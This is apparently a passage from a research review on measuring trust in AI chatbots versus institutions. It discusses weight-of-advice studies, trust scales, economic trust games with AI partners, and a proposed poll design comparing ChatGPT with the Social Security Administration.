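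The weight of advice is then r / (1 + r), where r is how precise people consider the adviser relative to themselves. Someone who considers the adviser equally precise gives a weight of 0.5, and someone who considers the adviser twice as precise gives 0.67. The person who moved from 200 to 240 treated the adviser as about two-thirds as precise. Two people with the same opinion of a chatbot will give its advice different weights if one of them knows more about potholes. Trust surveys measure only people's opinion of the source, so even honest answers wouldn't predict how far each person moves.

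### Advice from machines and from people

*Algorithm appreciation*, published by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore in 2019, is still the usual reference for comparing advice from algorithms with advice from people. Participants estimated things like a person's weight from a photograph or a song's future place in the charts. They moved further toward the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. This preference was weaker among experienced forecasters and when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues had reported in 2015 that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. In both studies the algorithm gave estimates but didn't converse or argue.

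Liu and Sinchaisri's experiment is closer to the comparison in the trust rankings. Its 69 participants forecast the outcomes of municipal tasks and saw numerical advice from a personal AI, an organisation's AI system or a human expert. The weight of advice was 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the human expert, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a sample this small. When participants saw recommendations from both AI systems, they gave their own estimate about a third of the weight, as the formula predicts for people who think both systems are as precise as their own judgement. In some rounds participants had to take an extra step to get the personal AI's advice, and some didn't try or didn't succeed. Weight of advice doesn't capture this part of reliance because it covers only people who have seen the advice.

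Chatbots can also argue for their advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability and then discuss five of them with an assistant, which argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. In their third experiment, with 420 students, the assistant was either right in all of the first four discussions or wrong in all of them. In the fifth, it always argued against the correct answer that the student had been most sure of.

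| Share who gave up their correct answer | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answer after each discussion | 67% | 21% |
| Students didn't learn the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, students relied about as much on an assistant that was always wrong as on one that had been right. The 10-point difference in reliance could be due to chance. Most people who ask a chatbot a legal or medical question get no such feedback, at least not soon.

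Other students in this experiment saw only a one-line hint from the "LLM Assistant" that named the answer. In the last round, 17% of them followed the hint, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. Yet students who had the conversation rated their adviser as more likely to be mistaken than those who got the hint did. Another group in the experiments rated the assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7 and still adopted its answer in 61% of the final discussions. A trust survey resembles the hint because respondents see a name and no argument, so it can't measure how persuasive a conversation will be.

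In the fourth experiment, 83% of participants followed the AI adviser and 65% followed a human one. The human advisers were other participants, so this shows that people follow a chatbot more often than an ordinary person who has to defend an assigned answer, but not that they follow it more often than an expert or an official. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured whether participants approved of an expert's opinion before and after a conversation with an AI. Across four versions of the AI, 38% to 44% switched from approving to rejecting. Of the kinds of trust the researchers measured, only trust in the AI's competence predicted who relied on it, which supports the view that people who follow a chatbot's advice are relying on it as a tool.

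People sometimes prefer a chatbot but don't act on that preference. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with an AI or a human adviser, or got no advice. They preferred the AI's advice, but donations didn't differ among the three groups. About a third of those with a human adviser doubted they were talking to a human, but excluding them didn't change the donation result.

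People also sometimes rely on AI as much as on humans, or more, while saying they trust it less. Everett and colleagues describe a study across several cultures in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones but changed their judgements about equally after advice from either. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, students trusted their human teaching staff more than AI but turned to AI more often. They mentioned its invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but found it socially easier to approach. Similarly, a person may trust the tax office to give the right answer but ask ChatGPT to avoid waiting on the phone or looking foolish. A survey could then rank the tax office higher for trust even if ChatGPT has more influence on what people put in their tax returns.

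None of these experiments compared a chatbot with a politician or a civil servant, so they can't show whether the 30-point lead in trust that CIP found goes with more reliance.

### How closely do trust and reliance go together?

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the studies that measured both trust in automated systems and dependence on them. The average correlation across people was quite low, so people who trust automation more don't necessarily depend on it more. In experiments that made the automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence. A rise in stated trust over several years could therefore overstate the change in people's behavior.

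Their review covers automation in general, but newer studies of AI advice have similar findings. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that, among 224 dermatologists, trust explained 5.8% of the variation in how much weight they gave the AI's advice. *Show me the evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between trust in an AI fact-checker and following its verdicts, so trust explained about 18% of the variation (the square of the correlation).

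The dermatologists' paper also reports that trust explained 24% of the variation in whether doctors accept the AI's advice when it is right, and 21% of the variation in whether they resist it when it is wrong. But the test statistics printed beside these percentages imply about 6% and 4%, so the larger figures are probably unsquared correlations. The direction of the effects matters more than their size. Doctors with more trust were more likely to accept good advice and less likely to resist bad advice.

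The link looks stronger when researchers ask people about their behaviour instead of observing it.

| Source | Measure of reliance | Variation that trust explains |
|---|---|---|
| *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* | Weight of advice | 6% |
| *Show me the evidence* | Agreement with the AI's verdicts | 18% |
| *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* | Participants' own reports of how often they use generative AI | 19% |
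| McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* | Intention to use an AI described in a story | More than 70%, together with other predictors |

In the last of these studies, people rated their trust in a system they had only read about, and then their intention to use it, on the same seven-point scale. Someone who has just said that a system is reliable is unlikely to say that they wouldn't use it.

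Trust ratings may be more informative about reliance than the top rows suggest, because behaviour in a short experiment is a noisy measure. A doctor may follow the AI on one image and not on another for reasons unrelated to trust, and this noise weakens any correlation. If half the variation in weight of advice and nine-tenths of the variation in trust ratings were signal, a true correlation of about 0.36 would appear as the 0.24 found among the dermatologists. Some studies have also found a strong link. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites one, along with several that found a clear gap, including one that coined the term "trust reliance paradox". But even a correlation of 0.36 would leave 87% of the variation in reliance unexplained by trust ratings.

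Researchers don't always distinguish trust from reliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the same 0.425 correlation as *Show me the evidence*, from the same questionnaire answers, but calls them "subjective reliance" where the earlier paper called them "subjective trust". If researchers can use both terms for the same answers, respondents can hardly know which one a pollster means by "trust".

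### What a tested scale adds

Most of the surveys in the rankings ask a single question about each thing they rank. Psychologists prefer scales, which are sets of items tested together. In *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) tested two scales on 1,485 people who watched a trustworthy or untrustworthy AI, either a self-driving car or a chatbot. One was the most widely used scale in the field, which Jian and colleagues wrote in 2000 for automated systems. It has seven items about trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five about distrust, such as "The system is deceptive".

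Jian and colleagues thought that trust and distrust were opposite ends of a single dimension. Scharowski and colleagues found that Jian's scale worked acceptably only after they removed some items and treated trust and distrust as separate factors. On this view, someone can have high levels of both. A lawyer might trust ChatGPT to tidy up a letter but actively distrust its citations.

Net trust is zero both for people who feel strong trust and strong distrust and for people who feel neither, although the two groups may behave quite differently. Pollsters preserve some of this difference when they publish both the share who trust and the share who distrust. They would preserve more by asking about trust and distrust separately, because a single question lets each respondent choose only one side.

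The two factors could also come from the scale's format. All the distrust items are negative statements and all the trust items are positive ones. Some people tend to agree with statements regardless of content (acquiescence), which weakens the negative correlation between the two sets of items and can make one attitude look like two. Other studies of the scale have also found two factors, but they used the same format, so they don't rule out this explanation.

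McGrath and colleagues tested the same 12 items by having 270 Americans read stories about AI that performed well or badly. Average trust was 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations higher for the AI that performed well. This unusually large effect appeared for a self-driving car, a virtual assistant and a medical app. A second study that varied the AI's integrity instead had similar results. McGrath and colleagues then cut the scale to three items. In two further studies, scores on the short form varied with the AI's trustworthiness and predicted people's intentions much as scores on the full scale did.

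Three items are few enough for a national poll, and they would let a pollster test for measurement equivalence. But they would still measure people's attitude to AI, not their reliance on it. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires, recommends measuring reliance, trust and dependency separately. It describes a newer scale for how people rely on AI while solving problems, which distinguishes reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative use. Someone who uses a chatbot cautiously every day and someone who copies its answers without reading them could have the same trust score.

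### Why a machine scale doesn't fit a parliament

More than half of studies reword the items they borrow, for example from "the system" to "the artificial intelligence". Scharowski and colleagues warn that even a change this small can alter what a scale measures, and that researchers rarely test for it. Replacing "the system" with "parliament" to compare trust in AI with trust in parliament is a much larger change.

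Many survey items assume that whatever is being rated has a task it can do correctly. "The system performs the task accurately" makes sense for a navigation app, but people disagree about what a parliament's task is. A voter who wants lower taxes and a voter who wants better hospitals can watch the same budget vote and reach opposite views of its accuracy, with neither mistaken about the facts. Most of this research uses John Lee and Katrina See's definition of trust as the expectation that an agent will help an individual achieve their goals, but a parliament has to frustrate some people's goals whenever it makes a decision.

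The scale may also leave out something that matters for trust in people. McGrath and colleagues expected people who generally trust others to score higher, but the first study found no significant link for any of the three AI systems, and the second found one only for the virtual assistant. Scores were related much more consistently to a general tendency to trust machines. A questionnaire that mostly captures attitudes to machines would be poorly suited to measuring trust in politicians.

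Some items do work for both AI and institutions. The scale in the warning-label experiment uses words such as "skilled", "authentic" and "has integrity", which people can apply to a chatbot or a legislator. Comparing the scores would still require measurement equivalence between chatbots and legislators, and the evidence gives reason to doubt it. PERITIA's researchers couldn't separate competence from goodwill in people's answers about government, whereas *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* found the two were separate for AI. If both findings hold, a chatbot can get a high total score because people think it is capable, even if they doubt its intentions, whereas a government that people think is dishonest tends to score lower on competence too.

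## What do trust games show when the partner is an AI or an institution?

People can say in a survey that they trust a chatbot or a government without risking anything. Economists often measure trust with a game in which one player hands money to another, who is free to keep it. *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) introduced the version that most researchers still use. Others have since replaced the human partner with a robot, an algorithm or a language model, and a few have looked for ways to replace it with a public institution.

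### How the game works

In the trust game, two strangers each start with $10. The sender passes x dollars to the receiver and keeps the rest. The experimenter triples the money on the way, so the receiver gets 3x and then decides how much, y, to send back. The two players finish with:

sender = 10 − x + y

receiver = 10 + 3x − y

Suppose the sender passes on $5. The receiver gets $15 and now has $25. If the receiver returns $7, the sender finishes with $12 and the receiver with $18, so both have gained. If the receiver returns nothing, the sender has $5 and the receiver $25. A receiver who cares only about money will return nothing, and a sender who expects this will send nothing. Each then keeps $10, although they could have shared $40 if the sender had passed on everything.

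Berg and colleagues had 32 pairs of students play a single round without learning who their partners were, so reputation, contracts and fear of punishment can't explain why anyone sent money. According to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a summary of the experiment, 30 of the 32 senders sent money, and the average amount sent was $5.16. Of the 28 receivers who were sent more than $1, 12 returned $1 or nothing, and 12 returned more than the sender had sent. Senders lost about 50 cents on average.

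In a second experiment, 28 new senders first saw how the earlier pairs had played. They sent about the same amount, $5.36, and made an average profit of $1.10. Most people will therefore trust a stranger with some money, even though they may not profit.

### Does the game agree with survey answers?

In 2000, Edward Glaeser and colleagues tested whether the standard survey question, whether most people can be trusted, predicts behaviour in a trust game. Among their Harvard students, the answers barely predicted how much someone would send. They better predicted how much someone would return as a receiver, so the question seemed to measure how trustworthy the respondents were. Questions about past behaviour, such as lending money to friends, predicted sending better.

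In 2013, Paola Sapienza, Anna Toldra-Simats and Luigi Zingales offered a possible explanation for why Glaeser's survey answers predicted returning money better than sending it. Sending money depends on the sender's belief about what the receiver will do and on the sender's own preferences, such as a taste for risk or for helping others. When the researchers asked senders how much they expected to get back, they found that the survey question mostly measures the belief. People also tend to expect others to behave as they would, so trustworthy people expect trustworthy partners.

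Studies with larger samples have since produced mixed results. In a 2021 study of a representative British sample, Sanchayan Banerjee, Matteo Galizzi and Rafael Hortala-Vallve found that behaviour in the game does predict stated trust, even after controlling for other social preferences. The OECD's Trustlab project, described in *Trust and its determinants* (2018), combined games with survey questions in six countries and found the two measures of trust in other people only loosely related. Its researchers concluded that the survey answers reflect a belief about other people's trustworthiness, along with some altruism, while the game reflects willingness to cooperate, and they recommend using both.

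If the same holds for AI, a survey question about trust in chatbots mostly measures what people expect a chatbot to do. Whether they would risk money on it also depends on their preferences, which the survey question doesn't measure.

### What else does the amount sent reflect?

A cautious person may send little to a receiver who is probably honest, because they would mind losing the money more than they would enjoy a profit. Generosity raises the amount sent. Some people send money because the experimenter triples it and the receiver will be glad of it, and would do so even if they expected nothing back.

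James Cox separated generosity from trust in 2004 by running a second version of the game in which the receiver couldn't return anything. Senders gave about $3.60 out of $10 in that version, compared with about $6 in the normal game. By this comparison, only about two-fifths of the money sent in the normal game depended on the hope of a return. Ashraf et al. (2006) point out in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* that senders lose money on average in many experiments, so if people sent money only as an investment, they would be repeatedly making bad investments.

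A little generosity is enough to make sending money worthwhile. Berg and colleagues' senders got back about 90 cents for each dollar they sent, so sending a dollar cost them 10 cents and left the receiver $2.10 better off. Anyone who values a dollar for the receiver at 5 cents or more should accept that loss. If the receiver is a machine and nobody benefits from its money, generosity gives the sender no reason to accept it. The same person, expecting the same return, could then send money to a human and none to the machine.

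*The determinants of trust* (Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues, 2024) tested many possible motives at once, including risk tolerance, views on redistribution and conformity. A total of 7,236 people played a trust game, in samples representative of Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, Britain and the United States. Expected returns, which the researchers took as a sign of self-interest, mattered for how much people sent but were not the only motive.

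Some people also dislike being cheated more than losing the same amount through bad luck, which economists call betrayal aversion. Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser measured it in 2004 by comparing risks that depended on a person with risks that depended on a lottery. In their game, the sender could take a safe outcome of 10 for each player or leave the decision to the partner, who could choose 15 for each or take 22 and leave the sender 8. The researchers asked senders how likely the fair outcome would have to be before they would take the risk.

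A sender who cared only about the average payoff would need a probability p at which 15p + 8(1 − p) = 10, or about 29%. Senders required about 54% on average when a person would decide, but only about 32% when a lottery decided with the same payoffs for both players. Risk and generosity were the same in both versions, so the 22-point difference reflects the dislike of being betrayed.

Many philosophers think a machine can't betray anyone. If senders agree, betrayal aversion will lead them to send more to an AI than to a person, even if they expect the same return from both. Generosity will lead them to send less to an AI when nobody gets the machine's money. A difference between the amounts sent to an AI and to a human therefore combines at least three things: what senders expect back, how much they mind being cheated, and whom they think they are helping.

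### Who gets the machine's money?

Experimenters decide whether the machine's earnings go to a person, and they don't always tell the players. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) reviews the instructions of 160 experiments in which people played economic games with machines. Two paid the machine's earnings to its programmer, and seven paid them to some other person. In 14, players learned that the machine itself earned the money, and in five they learned that nobody did. The other 132 didn't tell players who, if anyone, received the money.

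The researchers then tested whether this matters with 899 American players from Prolific. Each player repeatedly chose between two ways of dividing money with a partner, one better for the player and one better for the partner. In some games the partner had already made a move that the player could reward or punish. The table shows how often players chose the option better for the partner.

| Partner and beneficiary | Chose the partner's better option |
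|---|---|
| Human partner | 30% |
| Machine, and another participant gets the money | 24% |
| Machine, and its programmer gets the money | 24% |
| Machine, and players know nothing about the money | 14% |
| Machine, which keeps the money | 13% |
| Machine, and nobody gets the money | 9% |

Players who were not told where the money went were about as selfish as those who knew that the machine kept it. Von Schenk and colleagues think that people form convenient beliefs about where the money goes, which let them keep more of it without feeling guilty. These games measure how people treat a machine, not how far they trust it, but trust games also partly measure generosity. A finding that people sent less to an AI is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who would have received the money.

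Some newer experiments make clear who is paid when the partner is an AI. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), which uses economic games other than the trust game, the language model decides on behalf of another participant, whose payment depends on the decision.

### Games with chatbots and AI agents

Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026), in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, compared trust in a human with trust in an AI agent. They recruited 400 Americans through Prolific and matched the sample to the population by age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation. Sender and receiver each had 10 tokens. Some senders read that the receiver was a human and others that it was an AI agent. They also read that the receiver was either a partner who "wants what's best for you" or an opponent who wants what's best for themselves, and that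 the receiver's skill in the game was rated 1 or 10 out of 10.

On average, senders passed 5.58 tokens to humans and 4.89 to AI agents. The difference was only just statistically significant and came entirely from the receivers who wanted the best for themselves.

| Description of the receiver | Sent to a human | Sent to an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wants what's best for the sender | 6.31 | 6.32 |
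| Wants what's best for themselves | 4.85 | 3.47 |

The Collective Intelligence Project's "best interests" question is about the quality this experiment varied. When senders read that the receiver had their interests at heart, it made no difference whether the receiver was a person or a machine. Users of real chatbots get no such guarantee and have to judge for themselves. If they mostly assume that a chatbot is on their side but suspect that a politician isn't, a survey could rank the chatbot higher even if people have no general preference for machines.

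However, the description comes close to telling senders what the receiver will do, so the experiment shows more about how people respond to a reassurance than about what they believe about AI. The stakes were also tiny, since each token was worth a penny and the difference between what humans and AI agents received was worth even less. In the instructions that Samson and Zaleskiewicz quote, the receiver keeps whatever remains after the return, and nothing explains what an AI agent's payment is for or who would spend it. Senders who thought nobody would benefit had less reason to be generous to an AI agent.

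The skill ratings had a smaller effect. Senders passed on 5.56 tokens to skilled receivers and 4.89 to unskilled ones, and the effect didn't differ detectably between humans and AI agents. This is hard to interpret, because a receiver who is good at the game might be good at keeping the money. Surveys about chatbot accuracy measure something this game largely leaves out, since a receiver doesn't need knowledge to return money.

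In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil talk to a chatbot before playing a trust game with it. Each person talked for at least four minutes in their own language with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, usually about everyday things like food. Some versions had a human name and face, typed at varying speeds and used emojis. Some were warm and asked friendly questions. Others had both sets of features or neither.

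Participants then got 100 points, which they could exchange for real money, and chose how many to send to the chatbot. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the chatbot decided how many to return. People rated the most humanlike version as more human than the plainest one and wrote more messages to it, but they didn't send it more points. The difference was 0.002 standard deviations, and the researchers could rule out one as large as 0.2. People didn't send more points to the versions in between either.

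Each country had only about 100 people per version, so Schimmelpfennig and colleagues treat national differences as exploratory. The results for Brazil still show that a survey and a game can differ. Brazilians who talked to a more humanlike chatbot said they trusted it more, but the paper reports no matching increase in the points they sent.

The researchers told all participants that nobody knew how the AI made its decisions and that it was motivated to maximise its own points. Anyone who believed this had good reason to send nothing, because a receiver that maximises its own points in a single round returns nothing. Points sent to the chatbot therefore reflect generosity, curiosity, or doubt about the description, as well as trust. The experiment found that humanlike design didn't change the amount sent, but it had no human receivers, so it can't show whether people trust a chatbot less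 than a person.

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*. About 2,900 people, fairly representative of the British population in age, gender and education, played five economic games online. ChatGPT sometimes decided for one of the two players, who received the money it earned. In the trust game, both players started with 5 units of money. The sender could keep them all or pass on 2, which was tripled to 6, and the receiver could return anything from 0 to 6.

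Of the 1,936 people who made a decision for both cases, 74% sent money when a human would decide how much to return, and 62% did so when ChatGPT would decide. Because the same people made both decisions, at least 12% of them trusted a human but not ChatGPT. A generous player could help a person in both cases, so generosity explains less of the difference than it would if the machine kept the money. Generosity may still explain some of it, because von Schenk and colleagues' players were slightly less generous when they interacted with a person through a machine.

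As receivers, people also returned less when ChatGPT had decided to trust them on the other player's behalf (2.35 units on average) than when a human had made that decision (2.55). Previous experience with ChatGPT made little difference to how people reacted to it across the five games. In a questionnaire afterwards, they rated AI as slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than humans (2.08 against 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 4). In this study, people trusted humans more than AI in both the survey and the game.

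The senders were right to be careful, because ChatGPT often returned little as a receiver. Dvorak and colleagues had collected its decisions in advance. When people didn't know whether a human or ChatGPT would decide, they behaved as if they were playing with a human.

More than half of participants also let ChatGPT make the sender's decision for them (51% when the other player would know about it and 55% when they wouldn't). Delegating was tempting because it spared them from writing a short explanation of their choice. But the result suggests that people can be wary of a machine that decides what they get and still rely on one to make their own decisions.

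The ChatGPT version dates from January 2023 and the GPT-4o version from August 2024, so both are much older than the models people use now. A newer model might return more money, and people might expect it to.

Two other papers use language models in the game but don't measure trust in AI. In *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency*, receivers first send a message to persuade the sender, and AI helps them write it. The receiver is still a person, so the amount sent measures trust in that person. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) has language models play the game and explores using the most humanlike model as a stand-in for a large population of human players. Such a stand-in can suggest hypotheses about people, but confirming them requires data from human players.

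### Earlier games with algorithms and robots

Before chatbots became common, researchers usually described the machine in a sentence or two. In 2021, Jurgis Karpus and colleagues found that Americans trusted an AI partner about as much as a human one but were much less willing to repay its trust, which they called algorithm exploitation. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues repeated the experiment in Japan in the summer of 2021 and compared the two countries in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025).

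In their trust game, the sender could take a safe 30 points for each player or let the receiver decide. The receiver could choose 70 points for each player or take 100 and leave the sender nothing. Letting the receiver decide earns the sender more on average if the chance of an equal split is above 43%, because 70 × 0.43 is about 30. The points were worth real money to the human players.

| Share of players who chose to cooperate | Partner is human | Partner is AI |
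|---|---|---|
| Senders, United States | 74% | 78% |
| Senders, Japan | 68% | 79% |
| Receivers, United States | 75% | 34% |
| Receivers, Japan | 66% | 56% |

With roughly 100 senders in each group, the differences between human and AI partners in the first two rows could be due to chance. The clear result is in the third row, where two-thirds of American receivers took the 100 points after seeing that the AI had trusted them. Those Americans felt little guilt (0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6), while Japanese players who did the same felt more (2.5).

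Players read that the AI was "being developed to be sensitive to outcomes of its decisions", much as people are. The AI cooperated as often as the human players had, so players' trust in it was justified. The description mentions points that the AI can earn but no person who would receive them. If Americans saw no victim, taking all the money would have seemed selfish but harmless to them. A trust survey would miss this, because an American who expects an AI to be fair may call it trustworthy and still feel free to take advantage of it.

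In *Trust in Humans and Robots*, Schniter, Shields and Sznycer (2018) used a game with the original $10 stakes to compare a human receiver, a robot whose earnings went to nobody, and a robot that played for another person. The robots copied how human receivers had behaved in earlier games. Senders invested similar amounts in all three. If generosity accounts for most of the money people send, the robot that played for nobody should have received less.

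Schniter and colleagues had predicted this result. They argued that people invest partly to earn money and partly to learn how cooperative others are, and a robot that copies people serves both purposes. On this reading, senders in all three games were relying on how people tend to behave, and trust in the machine played little part. However, some emotions, such as gratitude, anger and guilt, differed between games with robots and games with humans, while frustration and contentment did not.

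In *Trust Toward Robots and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), participants played against hypothetical opponents described as AI or robots, or identified only by a human name or a nickname. They trusted a robot called jdrx894 most, and trusted opponents with that nickname more than those called Michael. *Promises and trust in human–robot interaction* (Cominelli, Feri and colleagues, 2021) adapted a trust game about promises to test whether people trust a humanlike robot differently from other kinds of partner.

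People trusted an AI about as much as a human in some games and less in others, and they did not clearly trust it more in any of them. The differences seem to depend on what the players knew about the machine. Players trusted the machine about as much as a human when Karpus and colleagues described an AI that weighs outcomes as people do, and when Schniter and colleagues used robots that copied people. Self-interested AI agents got less trust than self-interested humans.

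These results are compatible with surveys in which chatbots rank above politicians, because the human partner in the games was an anonymous stranger. Somebody can trust a stranger more than ChatGPT, and ChatGPT more than a politician. But the games are evidence against a general preference for trusting machines over people.

### Trustlab and implicit trust

Trustlab is the largest project to measure trust in both people and institutions. The OECD and its partners ran it between November 2016 and November 2017 with representative samples in France, Germany, Italy, South Korea, Slovenia and the United States. The trust game measured trust in other people, as usual. For institutions, the researchers used survey questions and an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people connect two ideas.

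In such a test, people sort words on a screen by pressing one of two keys as fast as they can. In one round, words for the government share a key with words such as "reliable", and in another they share a key with words such as "dishonest". Someone who associates the government with reliability will be faster in the "reliable" round. Researchers divide the difference between the two average response times by the standard deviation of that person's response times. If the averages are 700 milliseconds in the "reliable" round and 800 in the other, and the standard deviation is 250, the score is 0.4 in the government's favour.

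Researchers measure reaction times to get around people's efforts to present themselves well, since a difference of a tenth of a second is hard to fake. *Trust and its determinants*, a Trustlab paper, reports that the experimental results validated people's stated trust in institutions. This supports survey questions about government more strongly than the games support survey questions about trust in other people. Trust in government depended most on how honest people thought it was, and also on how satisfied they were with its performance.

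Chanita Intawan and Stephen Nicholson got a less reassuring result in the United States in 2018. Many Americans who said they distrusted the federal government still associated it with trustworthiness in an implicit test. One possible reason is that people's answers are harsher than their first reactions because complaining about Washington is normal in America. The two measures may also capture different things, with the quick association reflecting familiarity with the state and the survey answer reflecting an opinion about the people running it.

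Participants also risk nothing in an implicit test, so it shows what comes to mind quickly but not whether they would hand over money or a medical record. Scores vary a good deal when the same person takes a test twice, so they are better for comparing groups than for describing individuals.

### Officials and institutions as players

Individual officials can play trust games. In 2016, Daniel Enemark and colleagues recruited Zambian politicians who had narrowly won or lost an election. Chance largely decides such close races, so the winners and losers should have been similar beforehand. In behavioural games, those who had held office were more inclined to return favours than those who had lost. This shows how officials treat other players, but not how much citizens trust them. It also suggests that distrust of politicians could be mistaken.

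An experimenter could instead tell senders that the receiver works for the government and see whether they send less than they would to someone in another job. This would measure trust in a person with a certain job rather than in the government, because the receiver would decide alone how much to return and would keep the rest, neither of which a tax inspector can do at work.

Institutions can also take part without an individual to represent them, as in a study of rural Punjab, Pakistan, that Daron Acemoglu, Ali Cheema, Asim Khwaja and James Robinson published in 2020. People there can take a dispute to state courts or to local figures outside the state. The researchers told some people that the state courts had become faster. Those people said they were more likely to use the courts, and in two high-stakes games they allocated more money to the state and less to its local rivals. Their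 stated trust and their allocations changed in the same direction.

None of these experiments puts an AI and an institution in the same game. One obstacle is that the trust game measures trust because the receiver is free to keep everything, and an agency that follows rules is not. If the law fixes what a tax office pays back, a sender who passes on money is relying on the law and on the office's competence.

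The money is also a problem, because a stranger can spend $15 but the amount is too small to tempt a government. If the money went to the treasury, a sender might pass it on to support public services or keep it out of opposition to taxes. Neither decision would be much evidence of whether the government is trustworthy. A chatbot can't be tempted either, because it has no use for money unless a person or a company receives it. Comparing the two would require beneficiaries whom senders care about equally, and it is hard to think of a natural pair. For example, senders are unlikely to care equally about OpenAI's shareholders and a country's taxpayers.

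The institution would also have to agree to take part, because experimental economists generally avoid deceiving players and so can't invent a ministry's decision about how much to return. A company can give researchers access to its chatbot in minutes, but a ministry would need permission to play for money with citizens. If it did take part, it would probably return generous amounts to avoid bad publicity.

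The sender in a trust game can always keep the $10, but citizens can't opt out of most of what a government does. The game therefore applies only to the parts of government that people can avoid, such as an optional savings scheme or an advice line.

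## How would a sounder comparison be built?

A government advice line is a good place to start, because people can choose whether to use it and a chatbot can do the same job. Suppose a pollster wants to know whether Americans put more trust in ChatGPT or in the Social Security Administration, the federal agency that pays retirement benefits, for advice on claiming them. The study could take five steps, each of which would remove an error that affects some published rankings.

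### Step 1: Set one task and name both sources

The pollster asks how much respondents trust each source to answer the same question, such as how much a 63-year-old with a part-time job can claim in benefits. This keeps respondents from rating the chatbot on its recipes or the government on its wars. Naming the sources as ChatGPT and the agency's phone line also keeps people from picturing a bank's clumsy chatbot or the president.

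Pollsters already do parts of this. YouGov's question about a chatbot run by the federal government specified the operator and the task, but gave respondents nothing to compare it with. AP-NORC's summer poll asked how likely people would be to believe something that a particular source had verified, and 19% said very likely for federal agencies, compared with 9% for an AI bot. That question kept the task the same across sources but didn't specify what kind of claim had been verified.

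A single task can't represent all the others. In the Oxford Internet Institute's survey, trust in chatbots varied by 33 points between topics. The pollster should therefore write about ten tasks and give each respondent one at random. Some should suit ChatGPT, such as explaining an official letter in plain words, and others should suit the agency, such as confirming when a payment will arrive.

The agency also decides what claimants get, so its answer has an authority that ChatGPT's lacks, even when both are correct. Respondents may reasonably count this in the agency's favour, and the pollster has no reason to correct for it.

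### Step 2: Ask for a choice as well as two ratings

Respondents rate how far they trust each source's answer, and then say whose answer they would trust more. The options are ChatGPT, the advice line, both about the same, and don't know. The second question directly measures the share of people who trust ChatGPT more than the advice line, whereas separate trust percentages for each source can only put limits on that share. The pollster still needs the ratings, because someone who trusts neither source can still choose one over the other. A visible "don't know" option keeps people who have never used ChatGPT from counting against it.

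CIP's question about who would weigh people's interests more fairly, which CleanTechnica reported in August 2026, has nearly this form. AI led, with almost 40% to about 31%. With about 1,100 participants, the margin of error on that 9-point gap would be about 5 points in a random sample, so the lead is probably not due to chance.

CIP's post on the round omits the item, and CleanTechnica paraphrases it loosely. In CleanTechnica's account, one group "would trust an AI agent more" and the other would rather rely on a person's advice, which aren't answers to the same question. "A person" could be a neighbour, a judge or a member of parliament, so this item fixes the comparison but doesn't specify who the person is.

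### Step 3: Vary the wording at random, and ask what people pictured

Half of the respondents see "ChatGPT" and half see "an AI chatbot". Independently, half see "the Social Security Administration" and half see "the government". Reversing the order of the two sources for half the sample gives eight versions. Every respondent contributes to the comparisons of AI names, institution names and order, so the pollster doesn't need a new sample for each. The pollster can then measure how far the ranking depends on the names, which isn't possible with only one wording.

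After answering, a random fifth of respondents describe in their own words what they had in mind. This step matters even more in a study of several countries. Lau and Nugroho explain in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that awareness and use of AI vary so much that a question that is easy in one country could confuse people in another. Gallup is asking its AI questions in more than 140 countries in 2026.

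Source-label experiments show what names can do. Everyone reads the same text, and only the author's name differs, so any difference in the ratings comes from the name. Two of these experiments compared an AI with a public health body:

- Xu and colleagues showed 543 people corrections of false health claims. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports that the corrections worked better under the name of a government health authority than under a chatbot's name or with no source.
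- Leung, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence With Youth Codesign to Create Vaping Awareness Advertisements*, showed 614 Australians aged 16 to 25 a set of 50 adverts against vaping. The label read "Made with AI", "Made by the World Health Organization (WHO)" or a combination of the two, and one group saw no label. The labels made no clear difference. On a seven-point scale, the AI-made adverts averaged 4.77 for convincingness with the AI label and 4.91 with the WHO label.

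The results don't quite conflict. Readers can judge for themselves whether an advert interests them, but they usually can't check a medical claim, so they have more reason to consider who is making it. A question about benefit entitlement is more like the medical claim.

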